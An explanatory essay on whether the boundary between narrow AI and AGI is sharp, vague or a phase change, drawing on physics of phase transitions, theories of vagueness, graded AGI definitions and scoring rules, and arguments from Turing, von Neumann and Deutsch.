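# Is the boundary between narrow AI and AGI a sharp line, a fuzzy region or a phase change?

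## Three answers to the question, and what each would mean

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), engineers built programs that each did one kind of thing, such as playing chess, recognising speech or recommending films. Researchers call a system narrow AI if it can do only a limited set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. People disagree about how AI passes from narrow to general. Some expect a definite point at which a system becomes general, some expect a grey area, and others expect an abrupt change in how systems behave.

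In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2023) observes that people typically need to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system when its task or setting changes slightly, whereas a person carries what she has learned from one setting into another. Generality, in this sense, is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn, not how well it does each one. In the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general. A general system still has limits, since, as Goertzel points out, people are much better at some kinds of problem than at others, and any machine with finite time and memory will be too.

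The earliest use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology and warned in it of an arms race between automated military economies. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. He thought they would take unexpected forms and bypass the human level rather than stop at it.

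Hardly anyone took up the phrase, and it came into use by another route. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he said he dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". One alternative, "strong AI", already had a different meaning in the philosophy of mind, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built champion chess programs. The new term also recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. The book and a series of conferences then spread the term without an agreed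 definition, and Fortune (2026) still called it "stubbornly amorphous".

### A line, a region or a change of behaviour

If the boundary is a sharp line, every system that anyone could build either is an AGI or is not, with no borderline cases, just as every whole number is either odd or even. Someone can hold this view without knowing where the line is. But they must accept that somewhere in a long series of small improvements, a single one, perhaps learning one extra task, turns a system that is not an AGI into one that is.

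If the boundary is a fuzzy region, there are borderline cases that more testing would not always settle. Two people could know every fact about a machine and still have no way to decide whether to call it AGI. Goertzel compares AGI with life. Biologists have no precise definition of life, but they still study viruses, which are a borderline case.

Calling the boundary a phase change is a different kind of claim because it is about how systems behave. In a phase change, a system's overall behaviour changes abruptly when some smoothly varying quantity reaches a critical value. Measurement can support or refute such a claim, and the result would be the same if the term AGI didn't exist.

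AI researchers disagree about how continuous the boundary is. Goertzel uses the name "core AGI hypothesis" for the view that creating and studying systems with broad scope and strong powers of generalisation is fundamentally different from creating and studying narrower ones. He reports that most of the older AGI community worked on some version of this hypothesis, while people who came to the subject through the recent successes of neural networks tend to expect incremental improvement to lead to AGI. These views conflict less than they seem to, because two things can differ in kind even when the change between them is gradual, as with noon and midnight. The core hypothesis is about systems that are far apart, so it is compatible with a sharp line, a wide grey area or a phase change between them.

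### What a phase change is in water and in magnets

The idea of a phase change comes from physics, where it has a precise meaning. An experimenter smoothly varies one quantity, such as temperature, called the control parameter, and measures another, called the order parameter, whose change marks the transition. According to Leo Kadanoff's *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009), the order parameter is density for a liquid turning into a gas and magnetisation for a magnet. As water heats up, its density falls slightly with each degree until the boiling point, where the water turns to steam and the density drops abruptly to a small fraction of what it was. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition.

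Magnets can change in this way, but they can also change more gently. The atoms in a piece of iron act like tiny compass needles, and the magnetisation measures how far they line up. With no outside magnetic field, the atoms point in all directions above a critical temperature, and the magnetisation is zero. As the iron cools below that temperature, the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, which is called a continuous transition. The transition still happens at an exact point, because the magnetisation is zero on one side of the critical temperature and not on the other. Another sign of this point is that the magnet's sensitivity to a weak outside field becomes unboundedly large there, as the mathematical paper *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* sets out.

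The needles in the simplified magnet that Kadanoff describes can point only up or down. If the magnet stays cold and the outside field varies instead, from pointing up, through zero, to pointing down, the magnetisation keeps its size but reverses direction in one jump. The same material therefore changes continuously when temperature is the control parameter and abruptly when the field is. So the claim "AI will change abruptly" is incomplete until the speaker says what varies and what she would measure. For AI, the usual candidate for the control parameter is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. There is no equally obvious order parameter. It would have to be some measure of generality, and different measures might give different answers.

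First-order transitions often show hysteresis, which means that reversing the change requires going back past the point where it happened. Pure, still water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, but once frozen, it does not melt until it warms to 0 °C. If the arrival of general AI had this property, cutting compute back to the level at which it appeared would not undo it.

Strictly speaking, no finite object undergoes a phase transition, which matters for AI because it removes a tempting objection. Kadanoff's argument starts from the sum physicists use to derive a magnet's behaviour. The sum has one term for each possible arrangement of the magnet's atoms, and each term is an exponential, a smooth, positive function of temperature and field. A finite number of such terms adds up to something smooth and positive, and its logarithm, which physicists take next, is smooth too. Only an infinite sum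 can produce a true jump. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) states the general theorem that a sharp transition requires some infinity in the system, usually an infinite size. The point was once so contentious that the physicist Hendrik Kramers, chairing a session at a 1937 meeting, put a closely related question to a vote.

Kadanoff explains that in a finite magnet the magnetisation passes through zero along a slope, which gets steeper as the number of atoms grows, until a casual observer would call it a jump. So even a real phase change has some width, and showing that AI systems passed from narrow to general over a measurable range of compute would not refute the phase-change view. One steep curve would not establish it either, since steep curves have many causes. A transition that narrows as the systems get larger would be better evidence.

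### Four separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four different questions as one. The first is whether the term AGI has borderline cases. The second is whether capability jumps when developers add a little more compute or data. The third is whether capability jumps from one month or year to the next. The fourth is whether the effects on jobs, science or the balance of power between states would be sudden.

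An answer to any one of these questions leaves the others largely open. Capability could rise smoothly with compute and still leap within a year if developers bought a great deal of compute that year. It could also leap overnight in a laboratory but change little outside if the system were too expensive to run or its owner did not release it. The precision of a term is even less connected to whether the change it describes is sudden. "Avalanche" is a vague word, since no one can say exactly how much moving snow makes one, but it describes something that breaks loose all at once. Conversely, the law sets a precise age of majority, eighteen in many countries, although people mature gradually. An exact definition of AGI would therefore be no evidence that anything jumps at the line it draws.

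Some writers on AI combine these answers. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) describes a fuzzy boundary with sudden consequences. He expects a gradual and messy series of improvements to blur the line between narrow AI and AGI, but reports that many experts think machines that cross the threshold will be able to set off a recursive and accelerating process. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also treat the boundary as fuzzy, but lean towards more gradual consequences. They ground their discussion in a theoretical score, devised by Legg and Marcus Hutter, that averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Intelligence forms a continuum on that score, so they see no need for an exact threshold and use AGI informally for a system at the median human level on most cognitive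 tasks. They suggest that the arrival of AGI may be better pictured as a series of transformative changes than as a single step.

### A worked example

A simple curve shows how the first three questions fit together. Suppose that researchers fix a broad list of cognitive tasks and record the share on which the best AI system matches a typical person. Suppose also that this share follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped function

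f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))).

Here each increase of 1 in x means ten times as much effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The share reaches one half at x₀, and k sets how steep the curve is.

The share reaches a given value p at x = x₀ + ln(p/(1 − p))/k. The logarithm is ln 9, about 2.2, at 90% and −2.2 at 10%, so the transition from 10% to 90% spans about 4.4/k factors of ten. Converting that to time requires assuming a growth rate for effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate roughly tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, then round the result, 11.25, down to 10. They warn that the true figure could be significantly larger or smaller. The last column below shows the effect of a slower rate.

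| Steepness (k) | Growth in effective compute from 10% to 90% | Time at tenfold a year | Time at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 25,000-fold | 4.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 10 | about 2.8-fold | about 5 months | about 11 months |

Both curves are smooth everywhere, but with tenfold growth each year, a researcher who tested the best system annually would describe them very differently. With k = 1, she might see 10% one year and 23% the next. With k = 10, she might see 10% and then more than 99.9%, and report a jump, though a colleague who tested every month would have seen the climb. Neither curve is a phase change, because k is fixed. A curve would begin to look like one if k kept rising as the systems grew.

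The steepness of the curve also affects how much the vagueness of "AGI" matters. Suppose one person applies the term at 50% of the tasks and another at 80%. On the shallow curve, at tenfold growth, they disagree for nearly seventeen months about whether AGI has arrived. On the steep one they disagree for about seven weeks, and few people would care who was right. A committee could settle the disagreement in either case by defining AGI as starting at exactly 50%, but this wouldn't change the slope at that point.

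The formula leaves out effects on the world. Genewein and colleagues note that cognitive tasks that still required people would become bottlenecks in the economy. If so, a system that could do 90% of the list might change little while the remaining 10% delayed the rest. The largest effects could then come near the top of the curve, where progress on the list has almost stopped.

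## Is AGI a vague word? Philosophical accounts and graded definitions

Philosophers have argued about words with borderline cases since the fourth century BC, when Eubulides of Miletus is said to have asked how many grains of sand make a heap. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet anyone who keeps adding grains eventually has a heap. The puzzle is called the sorites, from the Greek word for heap.

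A similar puzzle arises for AGI. Suppose that researchers list 1,000 cognitive tasks, and that Sₙ is a system that matches a typical person on the first n of them and fails at the rest. The argument then runs:

1. S₁ is not an AGI.
2. For every n, if Sₙ is not an AGI, then Sₙ₊₁ is not an AGI.
3. Therefore S₁₀₀₀ is not an AGI.

The first premise describes something like a chess program. The second is hard to deny, because denying it means that mastering one particular task, perhaps converting the quantities in a recipe, turned a narrow system into a general one. Together the premises imply that S₁ is not an AGI, so S₂ is not, so S₃ is not, and so on for 999 steps. But S₁₀₀₀ matches people at everything on the list, so if anything is an AGI, it is. The argument also works in reverse: if we start from S₁₀₀₀ and remove one task at a time, we conclude that the chess program is an AGI.

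If an AGI matches people on most cognitive tasks, and "most" means more than half, then S₅₀₁ is the first AGI in the series. That stops the argument for this list, but other parts of the definition are still vague. Somebody had to decide whether translating French and translating Spanish are one task or two, how close a match has to be, and which people to use for comparison. Small changes to any of these choices start a new sorites.

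### Three replies to the argument

In *Vagueness* (1994), the philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects the second premise. His view, called epistemicism, is that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so some system in the series is the last one that is not an AGI. Williamson explains this ignorance by how words get their meanings. The meaning of "AGI" depends on how thousands of people use it, in a way too complicated for anyone to survey, and slightly different usage would have put the boundary a few tasks higher or lower. Someone who correctly guesses that the boundary is at task 612 could easily have been wrong, so she does not know where it is. More tests of the machines would not help her, because her ignorance is about the word.

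For an epistemicist, "there was a first AGI" is true of the series. The standard objection is that nothing in how people use the word could put the cutoff at 612 rather than 613. This objection seems stronger for "AGI" than for "heap", since few people used "AGI" in its early years and those who did never agreed on a meaning.

Kit Fine's 1975 paper *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* treats the meaning of a vague word as incomplete. Speakers could make the word precise in many ways without misusing it. On Fine's theory, called supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable cutoffs for AGI run from 501 to 900 tasks. Then "S₉₅₀ is an AGI" is true, "S₃₀₀ is an AGI" is false, and "S₇₀₀ is an AGI" is neither.

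Every acceptable cutoff makes some system the first AGI, so the sentence "one of these systems is the first AGI" is true. But different cutoffs make different systems the first, so no sentence of the form "Sₙ is the first AGI" is true. Critics find it hard to accept that a claim that something exists can be true when no particular instance of it is. The theory's advantage is that it keeps the ordinary laws of logic and preserves links between borderline cases. For example, "if S₇₀₀ is an AGI, then so is S₇₀₁" is true, even though neither half of that sentence is true or false on its own.

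Degree theories allow truth to come in amounts between 0 and 1. Joseph Goguen developed one in *The Logic of Inexact Concepts* (1969), building on Lotfi Zadeh's work on fuzzy sets. Suppose that "Sₙ is an AGI" has degree 0 up to S₅₀₀, then rises by 1/400 with each task until it reaches 1 at S₉₀₀. A common rule, which comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, gives "if A, then B" the degree

min(1, 1 − a + b),

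where a and b are the degrees of A and B. Inside the grey area, "if Sₙ is not an AGI, then Sₙ₊₁ is not an AGI" therefore has degree 1 − 1/400, or 0.9975. Each step is so nearly true that people accept it without noticing the loss, and 400 such losses lead from a fully true premise to a fully false conclusion.

On the same assumptions, the claim that the series contains a first AGI is half true. Its degree of truth is the highest that "this one is not an AGI and the next one is" reaches for any neighbouring pair, which is about 0.5, around S₇₀₀. But "S₇₀₀ is an AGI and S₇₀₀ is not an AGI" is also half true, although it looks like a contradiction. Fine raised an objection of this kind against degree theories.

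No laboratory builds all 1,000 systems. If a developer's best model matches people on 300 tasks and its successor matches them on 950, nobody builds a borderline case. On all three theories, there was then a first AGI, and everyone knows which system it was. The theories differ about actual machines only if developers build some in the grey area. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to expect that they will. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and doubted that people would agree even on the year. Williamson could accept that people would disagree about the year and still hold that there was such a moment.

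### Where the grey area begins

The cutoffs of 501 and 900 were invented, and real usage isn't exact enough to make S₅₀₀ the last system that is clearly not an AGI. Mastering one more task never seems to turn a clear case into a borderline one, so the phrase "clearly not an AGI" is open to a second sorites paradox. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that it can be unclear whether a case is borderline.

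Replacing a sharp line with a grey area doesn't remove the problem if the grey area has exact edges, because there are then two sharp lines instead of one. Supervaluationists usually reply that "acceptable way of making the word precise" is also vague, so their theory describes vagueness in vague language. Degree theorists have to explain why S₇₀₀ gets exactly 0.5 and not 0.51, and where full truth ends. Many of them treat the numbers as a convenient model whose exact values mean nothing. Epistemicism can answer the problem most easily. For Williamson, a clear case is roughly one that people can know to be a case, and people cannot always tell where the limits of their knowledge are.

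Adding categories does not remove the difficulty. A scheme that rates systems as "narrow", "borderline" or "general" needs two boundaries instead of one, and the same argument applies to each.

### Which abilities count

Each system in the thousand-task series can do everything its predecessor could and one thing more, so it is always clear which of two systems is more general. Real systems do not form such a series. One might solve hard mathematics problems but forget every conversation, while another learns steadily from experience but calculates badly. In *Philosophy of Language* (1964), William Alston distinguishes vagueness about how much of a quantity a word requires from vagueness about which combination of features it requires. His example of the second kind is "religion". Belief in gods, ritual and a moral code are typical of religions, but speakers have no rule for how many of these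 a practice can lack and still count as one.

People who dispute whether a system is an AGI often disagree about features in this way, and a more exact cutoff would not help them. In the June 2026 preprint *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones argues that three well-known proposals measure different quantities, rather than giving different estimates of the same one. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades how well a system performs and over how broad a range. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests for the separate mental abilities that psychologists measure in people. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

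Aguilera Briones traces the disagreement to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie, in a 1956 paper, called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People use such concepts to praise what they describe, and can weigh the concepts' several parts differently, so competent speakers go on disputing them however much evidence they share. Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's properties in "intelligence": the word is a term of praise, it has several parts, and rival groups use it while knowing that others contest it. He claims only a partial fit, and leaves open whether the rivals recognise a common exemplar, as Gallie required. The human mind is an obvious candidate, since Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. But Chollet could agree and still say that Hendrycks and colleagues measure the wrong thing about humans.

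To see how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones uses several families of definition, and evidence from 2024 and 2025, to judge the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance support the claim. Those based on psychological testing, learning efficiency or graded levels of capability do not, and economic definitions leave it undecided without evidence that the systems replace workers. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and he says others still need to try the procedure. Still, the verdicts differ because the definitions use different criteria, not because the scores are borderline.

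The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, and told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing quickly, but this also makes them poor at planning. If she is right, there is no single scale of generality. People could still check whether a machine matches humans on a list of tasks, but they would be testing a collection of separate skills, even if they called it general intelligence.

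Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, has a less pessimistic explanation. He compares the dispute to a drive from New York to the Bay Area. The driver doesn't need to know at the start whether Santa Cruz is part of the Bay Area. If the passengers are arguing about it an hour from San Francisco, that is a sign they are close.

If Irving is right, the dispute should fade once systems have passed every seriously proposed boundary, whereas if AGI is an essentially contested concept, the dispute should continue regardless of progress, because the parties want different things from the word. The driving comparison is limited because it treats progress as movement along a single road. A system can pass the boundary for knowledge years before the boundary for memory, so it may still be far from AGI in some respects. More intense argument also doesn't prove that AGI is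 close. As Aguilera Briones points out, the choice of definition affects company valuations and regulation, so people have reasons to argue about it however far away AGI is.

### Definitions with grades

Several researchers have proposed scales instead of a single boundary. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known one, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023. It rates a system separately for performance and breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the performance levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. An "emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled human. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this scale, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as a virtuoso narrow system and the chatbots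 of 2023 as emerging AGI.

The percentiles make the performance scale fairly exact. Breadth has only two values, narrow and general, and Scientific American notes that the paper does not say how many tasks a system must perform to count as general, or which tasks to use. A sorites argument about the number of tasks therefore applies to *Levels of AGI* much as it does to the term "AGI" on its own. Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was still an active area of research.

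Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as something a system either has or lacks. They argue that anyone who wants to forecast a system's impact needs to know how general it is, and they propose five levels of generality above a zero level for systems that can do nothing:

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer to related ones | AlphaGo |
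| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive task domains | – |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | – |

A system that matches people on most cognitive tasks would be at about G.4, and someone who reserves the term AGI for machines that can do everything would apply it only at G.5. The levels are much more informative than "narrow" or "general", but they do not make generality precise, because the scheme has no test for when tasks are "closely related" or where one domain ends and another starts. It also puts ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same level, although the latter could operate a computer and coordinate longer sequences of action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference on separate scales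 for autonomy, impact on the environment and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, grades systems by time instead. In the 2023 post *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he calls a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions better than experts who get one second. A one-hour AGI would have to do better at exams and short articles, and a one-month AGI at projects such as founding a company or writing a large piece of software. This definition measures generality as a length of time, and a system can move from seconds to months without anyone naming the day on which it became general. The phrases "most cognitive tasks" and "most human experts" are still vague, but they now make a system's value of t imprecise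 rather than leaving it unclear whether the system is an AGI at all.

### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues try to make both the list of abilities and the line explicit. They count an AI as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on people's test results. The theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10% (up to ten points in the table), and put the line for AGI at 100%.

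| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
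| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. This is a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the official scores are more than a year behind the strongest systems.

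The scores look more exact than the procedure behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples but provide no fixed test, and they accept that different graders may give different scores. They also chose which abilities to include. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the psychological theory has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, including touch and smell. Including them would have lowered every chatbot's score. The 100% threshold is also strict, since it represents an adult who has mastered everything on the list. A university graduate with a poor sense of rhythm would fall short of it.

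Even within this framework, people can disagree about whether a system has a particular feature. Developers partly make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by feeding it very large amounts of text at once, or by letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give them no credit under memory storage, because they consider them inefficient and inadequate for work that builds up over weeks. An employer who looks only at finished work might not care whether the model remembered last week's instructions or looked them up, and could agree with Hendrycks and colleagues on every test result while disagreeing about whether the system has a memory.

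### How the scoring rule moves the line

Treating the sum of the ten scores as the degree of generality assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on long-term memory storage. Its average is 90%, but its lowest score is 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia despite its high total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new should be called generally intelligent, and objects that equal weights let a fast but forgetful machine earn nine points by scoring 90% on speed.

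Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places the average and the minimum at two points on a continuous family of rules. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. The result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, as p approaches 0. It equals the harmonic mean at p = −1 and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. The next table keeps nine abilities at 100% and raises the tenth.

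| Tenth ability | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a committee set the threshold for AGI at 90%, the amnesiac system would already qualify under the average. Its tenth ability would have to reach about 35% under the geometric mean, about 47% under the harmonic mean, and 90% under the minimum. The four rules agree only at 100%, since no system can reach a perfect total with an imperfect part. Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold at 100%, so their choice of rule affects how far a system seems to be from AGI but not which systems qualify.

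It also affects how sudden the approach looks. When the tenth ability goes from 0% to 1%, the average barely moves, but the geometric mean rises from 0% to 63%. Someone who plotted only the geometric mean might suspect a phase change, though the system had gained only one percentage point in one ability. A real profile could show a similar jump. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that it scores 30% on long-term memory storage instead of 0%. On the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, the average would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from 0% to about 54%.

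Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, rather than zero, because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formulas still work. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved that figure to 8%. His preferred measure averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. In support of these lower figures, he notes that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and that GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on a different test. Two models on two tests are weak evidence, and percentages on unrelated scales could easily be close by chance.

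A developer can avoid choosing a rule by publishing the whole profile, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring how uneven leading models are, and proposes profiles and metrics to do it. Morris was also the lead author of *Levels of AGI*. A profile is more informative than a total, but it does not settle whether a system is an AGI, and it can be hard to tell from a profile how far the system is from AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

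Whether the change looks sudden also depends on when the last abilities improve. Suppose nine abilities climb steadily to 100% over ten years while memory stays at 0%, and then a new technique raises memory to 100% in a month. That month, the average rises by ten points and the minimum rises from 0% to 100%. If all ten abilities had climbed together over the ten years, the average and the minimum would have followed the same gradual curve.

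## Theoretical arguments for and against a threshold of generality

In the definitions covered so far, whoever wrote each definition chose where to draw the line for AGI. Several theorists have argued that there is also a natural threshold, at which a mind or a machine starts to behave differently regardless of what it is called. Each of their arguments needs a premise under which gradual improvement produces a jump. In some of them the jump is real, but it is in something other than generality.

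### Turing's atomic pile

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answers Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He says that perhaps a person can inject an idea into a machine, which responds a little and then falls quiet. He compares this to a neutron entering a small atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, and causing a disturbance that dies away. Above a critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggests that most human minds are subcritical, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seem to him very definitely subcritical. He then asks whether anyone can make a supercritical machine.

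The jump comes from the premise that ideas breed ideas at a steady average rate. If each idea leads directly to k new ones on average, a single idea produces a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

ideas, itself included, as long as k is below 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. From k = 1 upwards the sum has no limit. So a small improvement from 0.99 to 1.01 matters enormously, while one from 0.50 to 0.52 raises the total only from 2 to about 2.08.

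This is a phase change, with k as the control parameter and the chance that one idea starts an endless chain as the order parameter. If the number of new ideas each idea produces follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, that chance is zero up to k = 1, then about 2% at 1.01, 18% at 1.1 and 58% at 1.5. It grows from zero without a jump, like the magnetisation of cooling iron.

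The transition would be less sharp in a real mind, because memory fills up and good ideas on a subject run out. The sum also doesn't measure the quality of ideas. A program that keeps adding one to the last number it printed never stops, but nobody would call it creative. The main difficulty with using Turing's threshold as the boundary of AGI is that he puts most people below it, so an AGI that only matched a typical person would be subcritical by his estimate.

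Breadth could still help a system reach the critical point. If an idea in either of two fields leads on average to 0.7 new ideas in the same field and none in the other, every chain of ideas eventually dies out. If each idea also leads to 0.4 ideas in the other field, the average total is 1.1 new ideas, and a chain can go on forever. A system that carries ideas between fields could be supercritical when two equally able specialists working apart are not. Nobody has measured these numbers for people or machines, and Turing offered the comparison only as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

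### Von Neumann's machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a different critical size in 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began with two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. The second is that today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones.

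Von Neumann concluded that machines with more than some minimum number of parts can build others at least as complex as themselves, a process that can become "explosive", while machines with fewer parts can build only simpler ones. He thought the minimum was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, though he admitted he had no good estimate and said the number depends on how one defines the parts.

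His design separates the machine from its instructions. One component builds whatever a coded description specifies, and another copies descriptions. Given a description of themselves, the two components build a second pair and pass on a copy of the description. A longer description does not require a larger builder, so the builder can make something more complex than itself. Accidental changes to the description also pass to later generations, as mutations do. According to lecture notes from Binghamton University, the threshold is about this capacity to evolve, because even crystals can replicate without growing in complexity.

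The premise behind the jump is that one fixed machine can follow any description. Von Neumann had good grounds for this, since he could describe such machines on paper. He had less support for the claim that everything below the minimum degenerates, which he based mainly on the example of machine tools. A later formal treatment, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, assigns each machine a "generation rank" and proves that offspring usually have a lower rank than their parents and that a threshold of rank exists.

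Both versions of the threshold depend on one particular ability, building a better successor, which a system could gain before or after it matches people on most cognitive tasks. By "complication" von Neumann meant how involved a thing's purposeful operations are, a notion he called "vague, unscientific, and imperfect". A bacterium is above his threshold because its descendants can be more complex than it is, even though it has no human cognitive skills. Similarly, a narrow AI that could only design better AI systems might start an explosive series of them.

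### Deutsch and the jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a gradually improving system sometimes becomes universal in one step. For example, Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write every whole number. Deutsch believes that human minds are universal in a similar way. He argues that a mind that can create new explanations can, in principle, understand anything that anyone can understand, and that no mind is partly universal.

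David Deutsch's 2012 essay on AGI, on the Oxford Martin School's website, starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can be programmed to imitate any physical object in as much detail as one likes. Brains are physical objects, so he concludes that AGI must be possible. He nonetheless thought that the field had made no progress in six decades. In *Creative blocks*, the version in the magazine Aeon, he writes that what distinguishes human brains is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, includes the point that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, he calls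 AI and AGI almost opposites, because a program that plays chess or diagnoses diseases must obey, while people are "fundamentally disobedient".

Computational universality has a sharp threshold. A programming language either can express every computation that any computer can perform, a property called Turing completeness, or it cannot. If a language's only loops have the form "repeat this n times", with n fixed before the loop starts, every program in it eventually stops, and the language cannot express some functions that computers can calculate. Adding one instruction, "repeat until this condition holds", makes the language Turing complete.

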